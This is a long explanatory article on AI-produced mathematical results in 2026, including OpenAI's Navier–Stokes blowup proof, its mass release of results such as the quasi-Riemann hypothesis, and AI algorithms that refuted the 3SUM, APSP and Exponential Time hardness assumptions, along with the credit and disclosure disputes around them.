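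OpenAI also gave the system some easier questions, including whether an Euler flow can break down without any outside force. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours and concluded that it can. The proof in OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for the Euler equation* broadly resembles the layering strategy. It places an oscillation on a smooth flow, amplifies it and repeats the construction at further scales. It needs no outside force, and in that respect it goes further than what Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved for Euler.

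This success persuaded OpenAI's staff to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler proof and switched to a newer version of the model as its training continued. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others, including the group that found the solution. That group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the whole effort began.

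The agents produced about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, including some 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. By comparison, the successful runs behind the ten results of 1 August would have cost about $2,000 in tokens. The larger effort produced a solution to only one of the six open Millennium problems, although OpenAI had moved agents away from the others before they had spent much time on them.

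### A shrinking vortex

For every positive viscosity, OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that starts from rest and breaks down at time 1. Until then, all the motion stays inside a fixed region, and the total kinetic energy stays bounded.

One can find a force for any flow that doesn't compress the fluid by putting the flow into the left side of the equation and calling the result f. The hard part is choosing a flow that blows up while f stays smooth. A simpler equation, dx/dt − x² = f, has the same difficulty. If x = 1/(1 − t), both terms on the left become infinite at t = 1, but they cancel exactly and f is 0. If x = 2/(1 − t), they don't cancel, and f becomes infinite too.

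OpenAI's flow is a vortex whose core is a narrow column. Fluid spirals inward, speeding up as a skater does when pulling in their arms, and then escapes along the column, upward on one side and downward on the other. If τ is the time left, the column's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height shrinks like τ^(1/2 − h), and the fluid's speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100.

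Suppose h is 0.005 and τ falls by a factor of a million. The radius then shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the height by about 930, and the speed grows by about 1,070. Because the column's volume shrinks so quickly, its kinetic energy falls by a factor of about 800 even as the speed rises. (OpenAI compares the lengthening column to spaghetti, but in this example the ratio of its height to its radius increases by only about 7%.)

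Inside the column, the main terms of the equation balance. Far outside, the fluid circles the axis and slows down through friction, and this motion also needs no force. But joining the two regions would require a force that becomes infinite in the ring between them.

The proof replaces most of this force with the fluid's own motion. An extremely small outside force starts a series of oscillating pulses in the ring, and the surrounding flow makes them grow. When a pulse moves fast-spinning fluid outward and slow-spinning fluid inward, both movements carry spin outward. The pulses therefore exert a net push on the larger flow, even though their velocities average to zero over the oscillation. Two families of pulses, one carrying relatively more spin and the other relatively more motion along the axis, together supply the missing push. Further corrections remove the remaining errors, leaving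 a smooth force.

The pulses also fade at the right time. Fluid at different distances from the axis moves at different speeds, which squeezes each pulse into a finer pattern. Friction acts more strongly on finer patterns, so it eventually overcomes the pulse's growth.

Like the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, this construction starts with tiny oscillations, lets a larger flow amplify them, moves to finer and finer scales and keeps an outside force under control. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to the one Alpöge and Buckmaster had used. However, in a short post about the layering strategy, Tao (2026) noted that its ripples barely affect the larger flow, whereas OpenAI's proof depends on the effect of its pulses on the larger flow.

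OpenAI's paper has 16 references, none of them to work by Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. This omission is hard to defend, since the two had opened up the approach that uses an external force and the agents could read a copy of the internet. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," and added that he was happy for Buckmaster.

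### The Lean proof and the written proof

GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked a Lean proof in another 17 hours. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that it differs from the written proof, which runs to more than 160 pages, so the Lean check did not verify the written proof.

In one of their examples, a step recovers a function from its rate of change in a certain direction. To control the first m derivatives of that function, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of the input and the Lean proof uses m + 5, so the Lean version is weaker. This need not matter for the final theorem, because the functions have derivatives of every order. In another example, about the pressure, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

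Bastounis and colleagues also tested ChatGPT by giving it a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1 and asking for the same argument in Lean. Their proof used the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², but ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Aristotle had repaired ChatGPT's draft in much the same way when it formalized the Erdős problem on distinct multiples.

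Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the Navier–Stokes theorem is correct, but they argue that mathematicians still need to review the written proof in the usual way. Mathematicians will learn the method from that proof, and a false lemma in it could mislead them even though the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the institute's process for judging solutions as "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

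### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Buckmaster made his and Alpöge's results public just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. He apologized for the quality of the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop", and said that outside pressure had forced them to release it early.

By Buckmaster's account, the collaboration was private and involved neither employer. On 3 September, after rumours had spread and Alpöge had heard that OpenAI knew of their progress, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician there. He spoke with that mathematician and Bubeck on 6 September and learned that an internal model had proved a breakdown with a smooth force. This alarmed him, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. They first told him that they had simply given the model the problem statement. During the conversation, he says, he found out that a whole team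 had worked on it, had started the model on easier problems and had used Codex to write the prompt.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them and says he got no answer. He also reports two offers. Under one, OpenAI would publish its proof a day after the pair published theirs. Under the other, Buckmaster alone would write up the Navier–Stokes result and credit OpenAI's model with solving it. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* quotes his claim that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship". When Buckmaster said he might go public, he was asked why he would ruin his career. He declined both offers. He also wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

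OpenAI says that it contacted the pair after completing its own proof because it believed that they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It offered a joint announcement that would recognize their priority, and only then learned that they had solved the Euler problem with a force. It acknowledges their priority on that result. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair published it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

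Bubeck said on X, according to TNW, that he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says the conversation was about Buckmaster becoming lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that version. He also says the pair had acknowledged using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof. He apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career and says he took it back immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Bubeck and his colleagues had acted "with integrity and generosity throughout".

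The two accounts of the authorship question may describe the same offer, since both involve Buckmaster writing up OpenAI's proof without Alpöge. OpenAI's later description supports Buckmaster on human involvement. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the proof required "very little human input", but OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved the agents between them and passed ideas from group to group. The staff may still have contributed little mathematics, since Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

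The use of a force is weaker evidence that the pair's work influenced OpenAI. Statements C and D both mention a force, so the agents who received them didn't need a tip to consider one. The question about training data is harder to settle. The pair finished their Euler proof by 22 August, and OpenAI began training its new model on 28 August, so the dates don't rule out that the proof was in the training data. TNW points out that the answer depends on whether OpenAI could train on data from the products and plans the pair used. The rumour, at least, clearly influenced OpenAI, because without it the company might not have spent millions of dollars on these problems that week.

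### A breakdown without a force

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof that a Navier–Stokes flow can break down without any outside force. This is stronger than OpenAI's result, which allowed an outside force. They again relied heavily on AI, and a Lean proof accompanied the paper.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the strategy as one of several that specialists had expected to work. A computer first constructs an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales as the breakdown approaches. The proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to this flow. The equation x² = 2 is a much simpler example of the same idea. Since 1.41² is less than 2 and 1.42² is more than 2, an exact solution must lie between 1.41 and 1.42.

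The new proof, which gives the stronger result, therefore resembles the more familiar computer-assisted work that followed Hou and Luo more than it does the layer-based approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Few people had taken that approach, but OpenAI's solution owed much to it.

The pair and Matei Coiculescu also published a proof that an Euler flow can break down without a force, which OpenAI's agents had already shown in September. Tao calls that paper human-readable, but says the Navier–Stokes paper is readable only in a technical sense and will take more work to turn into a properly written proof.

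## Hundreds of results from single prompts: OpenAI's October release

On 6 October, a month after its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI published results on hundreds of other open problems. For most of them, a single agent produced the result from a single prompt, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

### About 4,000 problems, three hours per result

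OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems to the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. It estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid service whose models can think at length before they answer. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. The Navier–Stokes problem took 6,500 times as many tokens as the top of that range.

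At these prices, all the successes together would have cost less than $400,000, but OpenAI's average leaves out the failed attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the whole exercise would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

The output was 722 papers, which OpenAI sorted into 372 groups, equal to about 9% of the number of problems posed. Leech and colleagues report that, as of 10 October, OpenAI claimed a full solution for 63% of the groups (only about 6% of the 4,000 problems) and a solution in special cases for another 27%. Claude's rule for odd m solved a special case of Knuth's problem in this sense. In 78 groups, or 21%, the result is a counterexample. On 19 October, after OpenAI had withdrawn and repaired some papers, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gave the total as 377 results.

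Leech and colleagues report that the successes include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. That is 18% of the list, about twice the success rate on the 4,000. An AI ranking is only a rough guide to importance, but this result suggests that the successes were not mainly obscure questions.

### Coloured planes, cut-up shapes and equations in fractions

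*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists 40 groups in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics as of 7 October. The computer science results include slightly faster ways to multiply integers and compute Fourier transforms. Another is that programs with very little memory can compute the same things with or without random numbers.

One of the geometric results concerns how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The corners of a triangle with sides of length 1 need three colours, and a pattern of hexagons shows that seven are enough for the whole plane. Aubrey de Grey proved in 2018 that four are too few. OpenAI's model proved that five are also too few, so the minimum is now known to be either six or seven.

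In 1933 Karol Borsuk asked whether one can always cut a shape in n dimensions into n + 1 pieces that each have a smaller diameter than the whole. A disc, for example, needs three pieces. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that the answer is no in high dimensions. Thomas Jenrich found a counterexample in 64 dimensions in 2013, and the model found one in nine dimensions.

A result in logic settles a version of the tenth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list, which was to find an algorithm that can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for whole-number solutions, but they didn't know whether one could for solutions in fractions. The model proved that none can. An obvious approach is to find equations that have a solution in fractions exactly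 when a given fraction is a whole number, because an algorithm for fractions would then also handle whole numbers. Nobody has found such equations, and the model's proof doesn't need them.

This proof is 62 pages long and depends on two other new results from the same release. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed. A mistake in either could invalidate the answer to Hilbert's question.

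### Withdrawals, repairs and Lean labels

A mistake of this kind had already led OpenAI to withdraw three papers on 7 October, less than a day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one of them contained a sign error, which invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three was about Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, a test case for the Hodge conjecture, which is another Millennium problem.

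By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The 17 papers with known errors are a small share of the 722, but this count covers only errors found in four days, and several of the papers are hard to read even for specialists.

A complete Lean proof rules out sign errors, so it matters how many results have such a proof. According to the repository's README file, which *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites, roughly 42% of the main results have Lean formalizations, and "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

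Even the 42% should be read with caution. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) looks at 38 groups, 19 of which are labelled as having a formalized main result, but warns that such labels and file counts don't show that the code compiles or covers everything a group claims. For two of the 19, its inspection covered only part of the claim. It did find that the 276 Lean files for a graph colouring result state the theorem faithfully, using Mathlib's own definitions. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the claimed theorems across the whole release.

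### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the release is a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero a + bi of the zeta function with a between 0 and 1 has a = 1/2. The weaker form requires only that a never exceed some fixed number below 1, and OpenAI's model proved this for 7/8.

These zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the critical line, so the theorem also rules out any zeros with real part a below 1/8. Together, the two excluded regions make up a quarter of the strip. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin region along each edge, whose width shrinks toward zero with height.

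The wave from each zero grows like x^a, so if a is at most 7/8, the number of primes up to x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). The full Riemann hypothesis lowers this bound to about x^(1/2). The following figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| x | Primes up to x | Error allowed by 7/8 | Error allowed by the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
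| 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²² | 10²¹ | 10¹² |
| 10⁴⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁴⁵ | 10⁴² | 10²⁴ |

For x = 10¹², the new bound is nearly as large as the number of primes and therefore useless. It is about 5% of that number for x = 10²⁴ and about 0.01% for x = 10⁴⁸. The older bounds also shrank relative to the number of primes, but much more slowly, and none was as low as x raised to a fixed exponent below 1. Many applications need only a bound of that form. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that "the vast majority of consequences" of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the quasi version.

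The theorem also covers every Dirichlet L-function, with the same limit of 7/8. These functions multiply the terms of the zeta sum by a repeating pattern of coefficients. For example, the pattern 1, −1, −1, 1, 0 gives 1 − 1/2^s − 1/3^s + 1/4^s + 1/6^s − 1/7^s and so on. Number theorists use this function to compare the primes that leave remainder 1 or 4 when divided by 5 with those that leave 2 or 3. According to *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026), OpenAI's repository describes a Lean proof for both the zeta function and the Dirichlet L-functions.

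### How the proof finds a region without zeros

The proof turns the question about zeros into one about the size of an average. The reciprocal of the zeta function gives a simpler example of this idea:

1/ζ(s) = 1 − 1/2^s − 1/3^s − 1/5^s + 1/6^s − 1/7^s + …

Every coefficient in this series is 1, −1 or 0. If the first X coefficients never added up to more than about X^(7/8) in size, the series would stay finite for every a above 7/8. Zeta could then have no zeros there, because the reciprocal becomes infinite wherever zeta is zero.

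Nobody knew how to bound this sum well enough. Liu (2026) explains in *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* that the model used cubic theta series over the number field that contains the square root of −3. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) summarizes the proof in two stages. The first gives a preliminary limit of 11/12, and the second uses a modified average to reach 7/8.

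The proof is 199 pages long but contains few new concepts. It relies partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology pioneered, and Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The unit distance proof had also combined known tools in a way that specialists hadn't tried. This proof was more surprising, because number theorists had expected a result this strong to need new ideas. Leech and colleagues quote Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving the result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

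OpenAI also notes in its README that this result, the most celebrated theorem in the release, did not come from the standard procedure, so it does not show what the model can do with that procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more than three hours of computing, but that is a guess.

Other researchers soon adjusted the proof to lower the limit from 0.875. Liu reached about 0.87496, and *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reached 0.8748867, both tiny gains for a lot of work. Cureton and Thorner made a more useful extension, proving a limit of 31/32 for the corresponding functions of every number field. In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gave another argument, based on the number field of the Gaussian integers. Its author supplied the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it.

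### Landau–Siegel zeros

A Landau–Siegel zero would be a zero of a Dirichlet L-function at a real number extremely close to 1. The sum for the pattern 1, −1, −1, 1, 0 is about 0.43 at s = 1. If the function had a zero just below 1, this value would be almost 0. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the zeta function has no such zeros, but nobody could rule them out for all the other L-functions.

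Such a zero would make the distribution of primes extremely lopsided. Of the 24 primes below 100 other than 5, 10 leave remainder 1 or 4 when divided by 5, and 14 leave 2 or 3. As more primes are counted, each group's share approaches half. If a much longer pattern had a Landau–Siegel zero, nearly all the primes over a very long range would fall where the pattern is −1.

Mathematicians had proved that if such zeros existed, there would be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture can no longer be proved this way.

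The quasi-Riemann theorem already excludes Landau–Siegel zeros, because they would lie to the right of 7/8. OpenAI also released a separate, direct proof, which *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Kerr, 2026) lists as nine pages long.

Kerr's own version ends with a contradiction about the degree of a polynomial. A polynomial in one variable with five different zeros must have degree at least 5, and similar rules hold for several variables. Kerr constructs a polynomial F of degree at most D. One of these rules implies that F has degree at least ((N − 1)/3)^(4/3), where N measures how many points of a certain lattice the argument uses. Kerr chooses N so that this lower bound is greater than D.

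Ben Green of the University of Oxford obtained another version through conversations with OpenAI's Astra and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Tao called it particularly elegant and published his own sketch of the proof on 19 October. Jacob Pescador, Kevin Barreto and Roelof van Dijk then used Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to rework Green's version. Barreto's version is three pages long. He says he wanted to use more elementary tools, which also happened to shorten the proof.

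At least one of the simpler versions was longer than the original: the proof in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist* (Banks, 2026) has at least 19 pages, more than twice as many as OpenAI's. *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026) adds another proof and cites five of the others, so there were at least seven new versions within about a month.

These versions are a useful check on the result, because people had to understand the argument well enough to change it. Kerr told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. Instead, he asks a model to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself and goes back with more questions if he gets stuck. This is easier with a nine-page proof than with a 199-page one, and most of the release has received far less attention.

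### What OpenAI disclosed and what it left out

OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. For the others, outsiders can't tell whether the prompt contained just the problem or also a hint about how to solve it. GPT-5.5 succeeded on the unit distance conjecture with a small hint, which suggests that a hint could make a big difference.

OpenAI's announcement also doesn't explain how the company chose the 4,000 problems. A 9% success rate would be astonishing if they were the hardest questions in every field, but less so if the list favoured problems the model was likely to solve. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the two numbers don't show whether the problems became harder or the selection changed.

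The announcement also omits details about the roughly 3,600 problems that apparently went unsolved, including which ones they were, how often the model tried each and how many wrong proofs it produced. Mathematicians could use those details to see whether the model tends to fail in particular fields or on particular kinds of statement.

In its announcement, OpenAI described its published statistics, computing estimates and reasoning summaries as a contribution to openness. It promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases, and money for workshops and conferences on major AI results. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, the mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

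OpenAI did not accept the advisory group's request to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. It replied that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields faster. It also said it was working to release the model responsibly. Once the model is released, outsiders could try to repeat the ten runs whose prompts they have.

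## Algorithms that refuted hardness assumptions

Claude's answer to Knuth's problem was an explicit procedure, as were several AI results in theoretical computer science in October 2026. Computer scientists had assumed that algorithms like the October ones were impossible, and hundreds of theorems depended on those assumptions, whereas no other work had depended on the answer to Knuth's question.

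### Three problems and the assumptions about them

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to 0. For the list −8, −3, 1, 4, 7, the answer is yes, because −8 + 1 + 7 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers.

All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network. If the road from A to B is 2 km, the road from B to C is 3 km and the direct road from A to C is 9 km, the shortest route from A to C goes through B and is 5 km. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points.

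3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. For example, "x on, y on or z on" and "x off, y off or z off" both hold if x is on and y is off. Trying all settings takes 2ⁿ steps. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the record before October was about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 switches, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 10³⁰.

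Nobody could prove that these problems need so much time, so theorists assumed it and worked out what would follow. Their main tool was the reduction, which rewrites one problem as another. Suppose we have three lists of numbers and want to know whether a + b = c for some a in the first, b in the second and c in the third. We can mark the points (2a, 0), (c, 1) and (2b, 2) for all the numbers and look for a line through one point of each kind. The sum 3 + 5 = 8, for example, becomes the line through (6, 0), (8, 1) and (10, 2). A fast algorithm for finding such a line would therefore also solve this version of 3SUM quickly. If 3SUM is hard, the geometric problem is hard too, and spending years looking for a fast algorithm for it would be futile.

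### One algorithm for 3SUM and shortest paths

On 5 October, Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT published algorithms that refute the hardness assumptions about 3SUM and APSP. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Decades of earlier work had saved only factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. An internal Claude model discovered the central algorithm.

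Both problems reduce to a question about triangles. There are two large groups of n points each and a small group of D points, with some connections between the small group and each large one. For certain pairs of points, one from each large group, the task is to count the points in the small group that are connected to both.

This is the same as computing some of the entries in the product of an n × D matrix and a D × n matrix. Suppose we want n²/√D of the n² entries. Computing them one by one takes about n²√D steps, and computing the whole product with the best methods takes slightly more than n². Alman and Vassilevska Williams's version of Claude's algorithm takes about n²/D^0.063, which is less than writing down the whole product would take.

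The new algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Like Karatsuba's method for numbers, Coppersmith's applies an identity that saves multiplications, first to large blocks and then to smaller and smaller ones. The steps form a tree with single multiplications at the ends of its branches. The new algorithm skips every branch that leads only to unwanted entries.

This helps even though each entry needs many branches, because each entry shares all of them except one end branch with many other entries. A short list of wanted entries therefore needs relatively few branches in total. The additions that prepare the multiplications each involve only one of the two matrices, so the algorithm can do them once for each block and reuse the results.

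Theorists originally developed the reductions from 3SUM and APSP to the triangle problem as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Once the triangle problem turned out to be easier than expected, the same reductions gave faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. These algorithms also make many other problems faster to solve, such as comparing RNA structures and packing a knapsack.

A faster algorithm for 3SUM speeds up only the problems that reduce to 3SUM, though. The problem of points on three parallel lines is equivalent to 3SUM, so it now has a faster algorithm too. 3SUM also reduces to finding three points on a line among n arbitrary points in the plane, but nobody knows a reduction the other way. The faster algorithm therefore doesn't carry over to that problem, but 3SUM no longer provides evidence that it is hard.

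### How close people had come

An Anthropic employee gave Claude open problems in cryptography, without asking it to attack 3SUM. One problem involved constructions that rely on the difficulty of a related graph problem. Claude was supposed to verify and improve these constructions, but instead it found a faster way to solve the graph problem. The session used 16 million output tokens, with no human input.

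In September, Anthropic showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation. They cited known results in place of the parts that Claude had needlessly reinvented, removed the need for random choices and rewrote the proof for non-experts. They also turned the algorithm into a data structure that answers questions about single entries as they arrive, which refutes three more conjectures from 2019 for sufficiently thin matrices. After they finished the paper, an internal Anthropic model checked its main results in Lean.

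Vassilevska Williams had never believed the 2019 conjectures and had suggested the same approach to her students years earlier. She tried it with a different matrix identity, without success. Her student Shyan Akmal tried a few more identities, and his notes went untouched from March 2023.

After seeing Claude's proof, she gave these notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper with the conjectures to two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each refuted the conjectures within half an hour and found a fast triangle algorithm after one more prompt. Without the notes, both models failed in all three attempts. She concluded that she and Akmal could have reached the result with about an hour of Claude's time.

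This is good evidence that their idea mattered, even though she ran each model with the notes only once. But she already knew that Coppersmith's paper contained a working identity. In 2023, she and Akmal knew the paper well but would have had to choose it themselves.

### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. Under ETH, better algorithms could lower the 1.307 in the 3-SAT record to 1.1 or perhaps 1.01, but there is a limit above 1 that no algorithm can go below. Under a stronger version, SETH, this limit approaches 2 as each rule is allowed to name more switches.

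Both assumptions are false. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2^(C·n·log log n/√(log n)), where C is a constant. The factor log log n/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually runs faster than cⁿ for every c above 1. It also works for rules with any fixed number of switches, and it counts the solutions.

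OpenAI announced this on 26 October with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within a day and also has a Lean formalization. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper's page still describes humans as understanding only "some parts" of it.

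*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's version works. The algorithm counts solutions by representing each rule as a table. The table for "x on, y on or z on" has a 0 where all three switches are off and a 1 for each of the other seven settings. For any setting of all the switches, the product of the matching table entries is 1 if the setting satisfies every rule and 0 otherwise. Adding up these products gives the number of solutions, but with n switches there are 2ⁿ products to add.

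The algorithm therefore converts the rules into a network of larger tables in which every two tables share a string of bits. It gives each table its own copy of the shared bits and adds a test that is 1 if the copies agree and 0 if they don't. If we write a bit as 1 or −1, the test for two copies a and b of a bit is (1 + ab)/2. This is a sum of separate terms, and the algorithm can evaluate each term in whatever order takes the least computation.

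Doing this one bit at a time saves nothing, because the number of terms doubles with every bit. Anthropic's algorithm uses identities to handle the tests on many connections at once. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the procedure on the merged network.

Each further level of this procedure squares the number of tables and divides the exponent per shared bit by √2. Squaring the number of tables doubles its logarithm, so the exponent is inversely proportional to the square root of that logarithm. This gives the √(log n) in the running time.

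People did more work before OpenAI's announcement than before Anthropic's. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand, check and publish its result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before the release. The group also planned to write a fully human-readable proof and hold review meetings.

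Others soon simplified the argument. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter accounts within two days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, although they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions.

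### Multiplication and the Fourier transform

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. The standard fast method takes about n log n steps for n samples. The fastest ways to multiply very long numbers build on such transforms. OpenAI's October release contained slightly faster algorithms for both computing the transform and multiplying long numbers.

In 2021, David Harvey of UNSW Sydney and Joris van der Hoeven published a method for multiplying two n-bit numbers in about n log n steps, which most specialists thought was the best possible. OpenAI's model built on their method and lowered the bound to n × (log n)^(1 − ε), where ε = 2⁻¹⁸². Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls this a huge improvement despite the tiny ε. Progress between 1971 and 2021 saved only a factor of log log n, while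 the new algorithm saves a factor of (log n)^ε, which eventually grows far larger.

Harvey had not read OpenAI's three papers on the subject, because he found them too hard to follow. He asked Claude Fable 5.1 to explain one of them, and after two weeks of hard work he understood only a small part. On 20 October he judged the result plausible but knew of no Lean proof.

### What fell and what survived

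Refuting ETH makes some problems easier. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of Independent Set, which asks for a large set of points in a network with no connections between them. Independent Set now has a subexponential algorithm because one can rewrite it as 3-SAT without many more variables. If the chosen points must form a connected network, the natural translation into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables instead of n, which cancels the speedup. For similar reasons, the new algorithms don't help with the travelling salesman problem.

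In Cluster Editing, the task is to add or delete at most k connections so that a network splits into separate groups, each fully connected inside. Cao and Chen conjectured that a subexponential algorithm exists for this problem, but others later disproved the conjecture under the assumption that ETH holds. ETH has since been refuted, and *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows that the conjecture was right.

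Most of the other theorems based on ETH need only small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any constant c below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent grows like n × log log n/√(log n), which eventually exceeds n^c for every such c.

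For a version of 3-SAT on flat networks, ETH ruled out running times substantially below 2^(n^0.5). The older hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.499). This is a much smaller loss than WIRED suggested in a headline that called decades of research "irrelevant". The replacement is also unproved, but Majdoddin offers some support for it by showing that certain algorithms of the same general type as Anthropic's can't refute it.

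P versus NP also remains open. It asks whether a computer can always find a solution quickly if it can check one quickly, where "quickly" means that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of n. Proving that the answer is yes would require an algorithm that fast for 3-SAT, and the new ones are far slower.

Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but still believes that P versus NP needs techniques AI won't find on its own. He says that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from even filling in the details of his proofs.

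### Why the practical gain is small

The new exponents are so close to the old ones that the savings appear only for extremely large inputs. The table omits constant factors and, for 3SUM and APSP, the small savings from earlier algorithms.

| Problem | Old bound | New bound | Value of n that halves the work |
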